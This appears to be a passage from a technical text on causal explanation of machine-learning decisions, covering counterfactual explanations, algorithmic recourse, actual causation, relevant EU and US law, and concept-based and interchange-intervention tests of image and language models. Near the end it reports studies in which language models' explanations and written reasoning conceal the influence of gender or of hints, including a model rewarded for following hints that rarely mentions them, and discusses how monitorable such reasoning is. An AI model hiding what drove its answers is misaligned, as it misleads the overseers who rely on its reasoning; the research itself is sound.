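3. Find out when and why each feature got its value, and remove those that are effects of the outcome. Check also whether earlier treatment has altered the recorded outcomes.
4. Draw the causal diagram with someone who knows the field, and include common causes that nobody recorded. If an important one is missing and no recorded feature blocks its path, go to step 8.
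5. Choose what to adjust for. Keep the common causes of the feature and the outcome, and leave out intermediate steps if the question is about the total effect.
6. Refit the model with those features, and estimate the effect with a partial dependence plot or double machine learning. Don't reuse a model that somebody built only for prediction.
7. Repeat the estimate with other types of model and other samples. Examine any feature that has a large weight but no association with the outcome on its own, since it may be a suppressor.
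8. Test the effect in a randomised experiment, or look for a cut-off or staggered introduction that comes close to one. If neither is possible, report the result as a hypothesis and list the assumptions behind it.

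## Telling a person what caused a decision and what would change it

A refused applicant usually wants to know what caused the refusal and what would lead to a different decision next time. A counterfactual explanation such as "With two more units of savings, you would have had the loan" seems to answer both, because it names something that counted against the applicant and also sounds like advice. The statement is exactly true of the lender's model, but an applicant who followed it as advice would save twice as much as necessary. One more unit would be enough, because larger savings would also lead the other bank to raise the applicant's credit limit, which would help the application too.

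### Finding the nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for such sentences into an optimisation problem. They keep the trained model f fixed and look for a new input x′ that solves

min_x′ max_λ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, y′ is the output they want, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes. The number λ sets the balance between them. In practice, the search increases λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

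For the refused applicant, the target score is −1. If d is the sum of the squared changes, the search raises all three inputs equally, because they have equal weights in the score. With λ = 1, each input rises by 0.29 and the score is −1.57. With λ = 10, each rises by 0.59 and the score is −1.12, and with λ = 100, each rises by 0.66 and the score is −1.01. As λ grows, the increase in each input approaches 0.67 and the score approaches −1.

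This is only one of many answers. The lender's formula responds to the sum of the three inputs, so any increases that add up to 2 win the loan, and the choice among them depends on the distance measure:

| Distance measure | Nearest input that wins the loan |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | Each input 0.67 higher |
| Sum of absolute changes | Any combination of increases that adds up to 2 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the input's usual variation | Credit limit 2 higher, nothing else |

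As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median distance from its median, then adding the results. Answers found with this measure tend to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. A black-box model can have several separate regions of favourable inputs, and a search for the nearest one may end in a different region depending on where it starts, so they run the search from several random starting points. They suggest that a varied set of answers may help a person more than the single nearest one.

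They tried the method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When they measured distance by squared changes, the method produced impossible students, including one with a negative grade average and others whose race was a fraction, although race was coded as 0 or 1. Restricting race to those two codes and using the recommended distance measure gave more sensible results. For one Black student, the explanation was that scoring 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and being white would have led to a prediction of average grades. No student could act on that explanation, but it shows that the network uses race.

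The method treats features as independent, and Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by pointing to people who want to check their records for mistakes. Correcting a mistyped income doesn't change the savings on file. The defence works for correcting records but not for advising people how to get a different decision, because a real change in income usually affects savings.

### Searching over actions

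Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, search for actions instead of inputs. Recourse means actions that a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi and colleagues treat each action as an intervention on a structural causal model of the person's circumstances, and solve

minimise cost(A), subject to h(x_A) being favourable

where A is a set of actions, h is the decision rule and x_A is the person's features after the actions have had their effects. To find x_A, the method uses Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

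In their example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000. If only one of these changed, the person would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

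The same calculation works for the refused applicant. Nobody has observed their repayment capacity, but the equations give L = I + S + U_Y + U_L. With the applicant's values, this is −2 = −1 − 1 + U_Y + U_L, so the chance terms U_Y and U_L add up to 0. If these terms stay the same, one more unit of savings raises repayment capacity by 1, so the other bank raises the credit limit from −2 to −1. The score becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 1) = −1, which is enough.

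| Action | Increase needed in the model alone | Increase needed when effects spread | Expected repayment capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 2 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Raise savings | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Raise the credit limit | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The figures for income and savings assume that the other bank reassesses the limit before the applicant reapplies. Until it does, one more unit of savings brings the score only to −1.5.

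An action can set a feature to a fixed value or add to its current value. Fixing savings at a certain level, as in do(S = 0), means they no longer depend on income. If someone receives a gift and continues to save part of their salary, their savings grow but still depend on income. Karimi and colleagues allow for both kinds of action. They also distinguish features a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only through other features, such as a credit score, and those that can't change, such as race.

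Using German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared causal recourse with advice taken directly from counterfactual explanations. For one 32-year-old man whom the model had classed as a risky customer, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. Causal recourse suggested applying a year later for $800 less credit, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people, the advice from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These comparisons rely on causal equations that the researchers fitted to the data. If those equations are correct, causal recourse can never require more effort, so the experiment measures how much effort it saves but doesn't test whether the equations are correct.

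### Being accepted and being able to repay

In the last row of the table, the applicant gets the loan but is no better able to repay it. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish acceptance, a favourable decision, from improvement, a favourable change in the actual outcome that the model predicts. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid. Cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and get them past the screening, but only something like a vaccination lowers their risk of being infected.

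Causal recourse aims at acceptance, so it can recommend cough drops. König and colleagues change the condition that an action has to meet:

P(Y is favourable | do(A), x) ≥ γ

where Y is the real outcome and γ is a chosen level of confidence. Only actions on causes of the outcome can help to meet this condition.

Suppose the lender considers a borrower able to repay if their capacity is at least −1. Given the applicant's record, their capacity has an expected value of −2 and a variance of 0.5, so if the chance terms follow a bell curve, the probability that it is high enough is about 8%. A higher credit limit doesn't change that probability. One more unit of savings raises it to 50%, the same as for anyone who only just qualifies, and about 2.2 more units would raise it from 8% to 95%.

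König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated data sets, using correct causal models. In one, a model predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs of skill such as activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse produced only recommendations to polish GitHub profiles, and the rate of improvement was close to zero. The improvement-focused method produced recommendations to get a degree or gain more experience, which made people better programmers but took more effort.

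An applicant who only wants the loan may therefore prefer the advice that is easier to follow. König and colleagues reply that a lender who promises to approve anyone who follows such advice will have to make wrong decisions, while one who promises nothing may still refuse people after they have made the effort. They accept that fooling a model can be justified if its task is morally questionable. Their argument is stronger for loans than for jobs, since a borrower who can't repay is also likely to suffer.

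### When the causal model is uncertain

A lender rarely knows the equations that connect its customers' incomes, savings and debts. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations nobody can, in general, guarantee recourse, unless the features a person changes have no effect on other features. More data, even from experiments, do not solve the problem.

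The proof uses two models that differ in how they produce one feature. For some people, one model sets this feature to a random whole number U between 0 and K, and the other sets it to K − U. Every value of U is equally likely, so the two models give the same probabilities for all records and all experimental results. But for a person whose U is 0, changing another feature would make this feature 0 in one model and K in the other.

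Karimi, von Kügelgen and their colleagues offer two ways to find actions that will probably work. One averages over many plausible sets of equations and requires the expected result to exceed the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The other estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, which requires only the causal diagram. In their experiments, methods using a single best guess at the equations often recommended actions that failed or took more effort than necessary.

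Both approaches assume no hidden common causes. *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects* (von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption for features with a limited number of values. It calculates the lowest and highest expected effects compatible with the data. If even the lowest is enough to change the decision, the action works on average.

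The causal diagram may also be uncertain. In the loan example with bell-curve chance terms, the lender's records fit equally well with the arrow between income and savings reversed. Savings might affect income by earning interest, for example. Under the reversed diagram, the applicant would need 0.71 more units of savings or 1 more unit of income. One more unit of either is enough under both diagrams, so the lender can recommend either change without knowing which diagram is right.

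Such an action isn't always available. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom it is unclear from the records whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each causal diagram fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and is only slightly harder. The method fits equations to every diagram compatible with the data, then searches for the easiest action that succeeds under all of them.

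With many diagrams, there may be no action that works under all of them. Li and colleagues therefore also allow an action to fail under some diagrams. This looser rule did worse than the stricter one in a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people. It increased the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436, but the number for whom the recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184, so the success rate dropped from 74% to 42%.

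### When the lender retrains its model

Someone who spends a year saving may find that the lender has a new model. Even retraining on the same records can change the decision, because several models may predict equally well from different combinations of features. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this problem, notes that counterfactual explanations from one such model often fail on the others. In the 2022 experiments with improvement-focused recourse, retraining hardly affected the success of its advice, but models of similar accuracy to the original were unlikely to accept people who had followed advice from the other methods.

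The advice can itself make retraining necessary. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study what happens when many people follow the same recommendation and the model's owner then retrains it on their data. If applicants are advised to increase their GitHub activity and use a tool that adds it automatically, activity no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model gives it less weight or none. Applicants who followed the advice can then be rejected again.

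The lender could cause the same problem by recommending higher credit limits. Suppose so many applicants get their limits raised as a favour that the limit is a poor indicator of repayment capacity. The lender drops it and uses I + S as its score. An applicant who raised only the limit scores −2 and is refused again, while one who saved an extra unit scores −1 and gets the loan.

König, Fokkema and their colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. Either the action changes an effect of the outcome, as with GitHub activity, or the decision or recommendation depends on such an effect. The second can cause problems even if people act only on real causes. In their example, the model accepts everyone with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, most of whom also lack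 autonomy, an unrecorded quality that programmers need. If these people get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, which lowers the average for graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects all graduates. They also prove that this cannot happen in systems with additive chance terms that stay the same, such as the loan example, if people act only on causes.

In an experiment based on college admissions data, retraining the model cut acceptance rates by nearly 80% among people who had followed counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse, but did not change them among people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The experiment made effects easier to change than causes, so the fall shows what can happen when people can easily fool the model. König, Fokkema and their colleagues advise lenders to recommend only actions that make people better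 qualified. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) goes further by calculating the recommendations and the retrained model together, but still assumes that the causal model is known.

### The cause of a single decision

Advice is about what to do next, but someone who thinks a refusal was wrong needs to know what caused it. So far, an input has counted as a cause of a decision if changing it would have changed the decision. This test fails when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both. Changing either one alone would not change the decision, because the other is enough for a refusal. A tester who changes one input at a time would therefore conclude that neither mattered.

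The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, to deal with such cases. They published it in 2001 and tightened it in 2005, after a counterexample showed that it allowed too many hypothetical changes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), by Halpern alone, introduced a simpler version, now called the modified definition. Under this version, X = x is a cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

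1. X = x and the event both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep their actual values, changing X to some other value prevents the event.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

Under the modified definition, low income alone is not a cause of the refusal, because changing it makes no difference while the default keeps its actual value or follows its usual equation. The same is true of the default. Changing both prevents the refusal, so the cause is the combination of low income and the default, and each is part of that cause.

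The 2001 and 2005 versions give a different answer because they let the tester set other variables to values they did not actually have. If the tester removes the default, the lender still refuses the applicant with a low income but approves the loan with a higher one, so low income is a cause by itself. The default is also a cause by itself. The 2015 paper proves that any part of a cause in the modified definition is a cause in both earlier versions, and remarks that what people call causes in everyday language are often only parts of causes in the modified one. It also says that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right, only to show that it is useful. For this applicant, the modified version is more useful because it shows that both the income and the default have to change.

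The result can also depend on steps inside the software. Suppose the program checks for defaults first and looks at income only if it finds none. Because this applicant has a default, the program never checks income. To apply the modified definition, the tester removes the default but keeps the income check as it actually was, producing no refusal. The refusal then disappears, so the default alone is the cause. Both programs give the same output for every input, so testing from outside can't reveal which one the lender uses.

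Structural equations also leave out some of what people consider when they name causes. The refusal would not have happened if the applicant had never applied, but few people would call the application its cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that structural equations are not enough and adds a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. Whoever writes an explanation for an applicant has to make a similar selection, and should be able to say why they mention some causes and leave out others.

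### Sufficient reasons and reasons that guide action

In a 2005 companion paper, Halpern and Pearl defined explanation separately from causation and made it depend on what the listener already knows. Roughly, a fact explains an event if it would be enough to bring the event about in every situation that the listener considers possible and in which the fact holds. It must also contain nothing superfluous, and the listener must not already know it. "We have a record of a default" would be an explanation for an applicant who knows the rule but not what the lender has on file, but not for someone who already knew about the record.

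This explanation gives a sufficient reason for the refusal, but the applicant could spend months getting the default removed and still be refused because of their income. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) formally defines sufficient explanations and counterfactual explanations separately, and argues that each can guide action in different circumstances. A refused applicant needs the counterfactual kind: "With a higher income and no default, we would have lent to you." A sufficient reason is more useful to an approved applicant who expects to apply again, because it identifies the adequate income and default-free record they have to maintain. Beckers then defines actual causation in terms of these two kinds of explanation, whereas explanation is usually defined in terms of causation.

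People may also want to overturn a decision without changing anything about themselves. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting a past decision from recourse, which aims to change a future one. To contest a decision, a person needs grounds to demand that the lender withdraw it. Huang and Grote doubt that the usual counterfactual explanations provide these grounds, since they are an inefficient way of finding errors in the data or the computation. "With two more units of savings, you would have had the loan" gives the applicant no hint that the lender may have recorded the wrong income.

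Their remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. If the default on file for the applicant with a low income belongs to someone else, the applicant could ask what would happen without it, learn that they would still be refused, and then ask about a higher income as well. They would then know that correcting the record is necessary but not enough. Advice on how to improve can't replace such questions. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup make the same point with a person whom a model classifies as a Covid risk because of their country of origin. Advising them to get vaccinated might be sound, but it hides their grounds for complaint.

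### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and suggested that companies could provide counterfactual explanations anyway.

The EU Court of Justice has since taken a broader view. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the right of access in Article 15 entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the system used their data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step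 is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

A model-only counterfactual explanation comes close to what the Court described, and it needs no causal model of the applicant's finances because the duty concerns how the system used the data. A single counterfactual may still not explain enough. For example, "With an average credit limit, the lender would have approved this loan" doesn't mention that income and savings had the same weights in the score. Several variations, including some that change several inputs at once, would explain the procedure better.

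Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. Where other EU law does not already provide such a right, the person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A counterfactual explanation can help explain the main elements, but it does not reveal whether an employee reviewed the score or could have overruled it, so it does not satisfy Article 86 by itself.

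Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86 for postponement, but the article depends on that classification. Anyone relying on Article 86 should therefore check the Act's current text.

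In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons, known as an adverse-action notice. Telling them that their score was too low is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

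A model-only counterfactual explanation is a poor fit here because it uses the features that are easiest to change or nearest, and these may not include every principal reason. A feature attribution is more suitable. One method accepted in the commentary is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For a score that adds up its terms, this is the same as ranking the marginal Shapley values, so the refused applicant's notice would list the credit limit first, followed by income and savings.

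None of these rules requires the lender to say what would make the applicant better able to repay. A lender that wants to offer such advice can put it in the same letter, as long as it keeps the advice separate from the reasons for the refusal:

"Your score was −2, and we lend at −1 or above. Your credit limit at another bank lowered the score most, and your income and savings each lowered it by a smaller, equal amount. We would have approved the loan if your credit limit had been average and your income and savings the same. If you save one more unit and your other bank then reassesses your limit, we expect to approve a new application. A higher limit without more income or savings would not make you better able to repay, and we may stop using the limit in our score."

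## Explaining image and language models by changing concepts and internal states

The lender's score has three inputs, and an applicant knows what each means. A typical image classifier has about 150,000 inputs (three colour values for each of some 50,000 pixels), and a language model takes in a long sequence of words and word fragments. A tester can still change any input and rerun the model, but learning that pixel 40,312 was dark would not help anybody understand why a model classified an X-ray as showing pneumonia.

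### Pixels, words and concepts

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020; final version 2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that explanations of black-box models should use concepts rather than pixels. Concepts are properties that people have words for, such as the lighting of a photograph or the shape of a bird's wing. Changing a single pixel usually makes almost no difference to a model's output, but changing many together can make a large one. For example, photographing the same object against a different background may change its classification completely. Concepts are also more often things that people can act on.

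Words have a similar problem. If a job application refers to the candidate as "she", "her" and "Ms", deleting any one of these words probably won't change a model's output, because the other two still indicate the candidate's gender.

Methods such as LIME and SHAP can group pixels into regions and highlight the important ones. When Sani and colleagues applied both methods to a bird classifier and a pneumonia detector, the highlighted regions covered much of the bird or large parts of the lungs. The shape, pattern and colour of a wing occupy the same pixels, so the reader can't tell from a highlighted wing which of them affected the output.

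Moving to concepts has a cost, however. Experiments on the lender's score are free of hidden common causes because the tester sets every input. Concepts are not inputs. An archive of X-rays may come with a radiologist's labels, such as "fluid around the lungs", but the model receives only the pixels. The causal chain runs

disease → findings → pixels → output

Suppose pneumonia causes two findings, and the model responds only to the pixels that show the first. The second will still be more common in X-rays that the model classifies as pneumonia, because the disease causes both. An analyst with labels for both findings could adjust for the first. Without a label for the first finding, the analyst may wrongly conclude that the second affected the output. Nobody can be sure that a list of labels contains every concept a model responds to.

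Shapley values over concepts can be wrong for the same reason. In one of Sani and colleagues' examples, the output contains the term μZ₁Z₃, and the analyst has no labels for Z₃. When Z₁ is average, the calculation gives it a Shapley value of zero. The correct value is −½μ times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃, which is zero only if the two concepts are uncorrelated.

### Learning a causal diagram from labelled images

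Sani and colleagues therefore use a method that allows for missing concepts. It needs a table with the concept labels of each image and the model's output for it, and the analyst doesn't even have to be able to run the model. An existing algorithm called fast causal inference (FCI) then works in three steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, counting the output as one of them.
2. Erase the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or among images that agree on certain other concepts.
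3. Work out the direction of the remaining lines from the pattern of independences, given that the model's output cannot change what is in the image.

The lines that end at the output can take three forms:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| concept → output | The concept is a cause of the output, directly or through other concepts |
| concept ↔ output | The concept is not a cause, and a hidden common cause connects the two |
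| concept o→ output | The concept may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out a hidden common cause |

A simulation by Sani and colleagues shows how data can reveal a cause that nobody recorded. They generated pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, in which circles and horizontal bars each made triangles more likely. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, then withheld the labels for horizontal bars from FCI. This left a correlation between triangles and the output that no recorded feature could explain.

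Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles affected the output, circles would affect it too. But circles and the output were independent. The algorithm therefore concluded that triangles were not a cause and drew a double-headed arrow, which also indicates that an important concept is missing. It correctly classed vertical bars as a possible cause. The reasoning depends on the faithfulness assumption that no two effects exactly cancel out. It also depends on luck, because without a concept like the circles, the algorithm could not have determined from the records whether triangles affected the output.

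The first of two experiments on real images used a neural network that sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, with 87% accuracy on test images. The photographs had labels for 26 attributes. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. Wing colour was not among them. Highlighting the wing in a photograph cannot separate the role of its colour from that of its shape or pattern.

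The second experiment used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from pneumonia patients, and a network with 75% accuracy. Of seven findings, the most stable possible causes of the network's output were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and "infiltration", a radiologist's term for unusually dense patches. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring, since doctors associate all three with pneumonia. But a faithful explanation has to match the model, and a model with 75% accuracy may well respond to things a doctor would ignore. The choice of images is also a problem, because the X-rays without pneumonia all came from reports with no findings, so any finding meant that the image was from a pneumonia patient. This alone would connect the findings to the output of any network that had learned something about the disease.

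The method also depends on people to label the concepts. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract them automatically but found none suitable, partly because the extracted features often don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. If the records can't rule out hidden common causes, the diagram may contain few definite arrows.

### Editing one concept in an image

Someone who can run the model can test a concept more directly by changing it in the image and leaving everything else alone. Sani and colleagues describe two cases. In 2019 researchers compared the same photographs of skin with and without violet markings, and found that the markings substantially affected how likely a commercial system was to classify a mole as cancerous. In 2020 Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When somebody crudely recoloured the skin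 beige, the label changed to "monocular". Google apologised and revised the system, but said it had no evidence of systematic bias related to skin tone.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, turn such edits into a general method with three parts: the classifier, a causal model of the concepts, and an image generator that redraws a picture to match a new list of concepts. Their main measure is the probability of sufficiency, a counterfactual quantity that Pearl defined. For a concept with actual value z and a classifier with actual output y, it is

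P(output would have been y′, had the concept been z′ | z, y)

In words, it is the probability that changing the concept would have been enough to change the output.

They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that labels people as young or old. Among people it had classified as young, adding grey hair changed the label to "old" in 32% of cases, and adding glasses did so in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the label for 58% of the men and 18% of the women, a difference an auditor would want to investigate.

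The causal model matters when one concept affects others. When the generator aged one woman's image without adding grey hair or glasses, the classifier still labelled her as young. Adding either or both changed the label. Under the causal model, the probability that old age would have given her grey hair, glasses or both was 12%, so the probability of sufficiency was also 12%. A calculation that treated the concepts as independent gave 0%.

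A second classifier rated attractiveness. Among young women without make-up whom it rated as unattractive, adding make-up was enough to change the rating in 41% of cases if the edit included knock-on changes to the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and in 35% if it didn't. Whether to include these knock-on changes is the same choice as between causal and marginal Shapley values. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier responds to make-up alone needs the 35% figure.

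Bjøru and colleagues also compared their results with TCAV, an older method that finds a direction in the network's internal states for a concept and measures how often a small step in that direction raises the classifier's score. For women whom the classifier rated as unattractive, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a value of 0.995 out of 1, but drawing arched eyebrows onto the photographs changed the rating in only 3% of cases. One possible reason is that TCAV learns its directions from photographs in which arched eyebrows occur together with other features. The two methods also measure different things, because a step can raise the classifier's score without taking it over the threshold that changes the rating.

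These figures are reliable only to the extent that the edits and the causal model are accurate. A language model helped to choose the directions of the arrows, and some arrows, such as one from gender to smiling, are debatable. The pictures with grey hair had visibly lower quality, which may have contributed to the change in label. The generator could also change how old a person looked when it was supposed to keep age fixed. A useful control would be to redraw each picture without changing any concept and count how often the output changes anyway.

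### Checking the reasons a language model gives

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer in terms of concepts. But this explanation is also output from the model, and it may have little to do with what produced the answer. A fluent explanation can persuade readers whether or not it is faithful.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests such explanations by intervention. In one example, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, the model chose B 74% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the two genders and changed nothing else. If gender had played no part, the model would still have favoured B. Instead, it chose A, now the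 woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

Their method turns this comparison into two numbers for every concept in a question. The first is the causal concept effect, which measures how much the answers change when only that concept changes:

CE = average over alternative values c′ of D_KL(answers with c′ ‖ original answers)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning they are identical. For the swap of genders, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that imply the concept influenced the answer, and it was zero for gender.

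A model's explanations for one question count as faithful if the two numbers are highly correlated across the question's concepts. To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts in each question, rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed, and note which concepts the explanations present as influential. They then run the model being tested several times on each version. Because each question contains only a few concepts, they use a statistical model to pool information across similar questions.

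They applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of bias and, less expectedly, of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. Identifying the concept that an explanation misrepresents is more useful than giving a single score. For example, an employer who learns that a model's explanations conceal the influence of gender can stop using the model to compare men with women.

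The test has weaknesses. The second language model may change more than it should when it rewrites a question, and the method would then attribute the effect of the accidental change to the wrong concept. Neither number reflects the direction of a concept's effect, so an explanation that presents a candidate's age as an advantage would count as faithful even if age had counted against the candidate.

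### Written reasoning before the answer

Newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it could affect the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer to the hinted option. On average across six kinds of hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

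They also trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings the hint appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A model can follow a hint without working anything out, which may be why its written reasoning can omit the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. The intermediate steps are then part of the computation, like a person's notes during a long multiplication. A tester can check whether a step matters by inserting a mistake into it, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether the answer changes. If it never does, the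 answer probably doesn't depend on that step.

This argument becomes less reassuring as models need the written steps less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader is less able to detect problems in it. Both results concern models from 2026, so the figures from 2025 may understate how much reasoning now goes unwritten. These results are a reason to examine the computation itself.

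### Swapping one internal state

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into the next. An analyst can often read a quantity such as the patient's age from a state, meaning some part of these lists. This result is at the level of association, because the state may contain the age without the network using it, just as the lender's files may contain a shoe size that does not affect the score.

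Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether the network uses a state as an analyst supposes. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. An analyst proposes that it follows a simple algorithm: first calculate the partial sum S = a + b, then add c. The analyst also proposes that one particular internal state, h, holds S. The test has five steps:

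1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). The output is 6, and h should hold 3.
2. Run it on a source input, say (4, 6, 9). The output is 19, and h should hold 10.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite h with its value from the source run, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With S = 10 and c = 3, it gives 13.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

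Step 3 is an intervention in Pearl's sense, since it cuts h off from its usual causes. Other hypotheses about h predict different outputs for the same swap:

| What h holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| a + b | 13 |
| b + c | 16 |
| The total | 19 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. If it is 100%, the algorithm correctly predicts the network's behaviour both on ordinary inputs and under these swaps.

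A quantity may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds S − c, another holds 2c, and the network adds them, so neither neuron holds S by itself. In the example, swapping only the first neuron's value gives 1 + 6 = 7. But the analyst can describe the same two numbers as S and c, replace S with 10, and convert back to neuron values. The neurons then hold 7 and 6, which add up to 13. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues published a method called distributed alignment search, which learns such re-descriptions from examples but allows only linear ones, in which each new quantity is a weighted sum of the old ones.

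In the same year, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lay between two limits. They found states that behaved like two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit.

### When the mapping does the work

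The method needs a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated that map can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

If different inputs always produce different internal states, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an internal state that makes the network produce that output. The test then succeeds regardless of what the network normally computes.

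Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task at all, but the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% with a flexible map.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the theory that networks store concepts in a roughly linear way. Sutter and colleagues answer that the conclusion then depends on that theory, and that nobody has a principled way to balance the maps' complexity against their accuracy.

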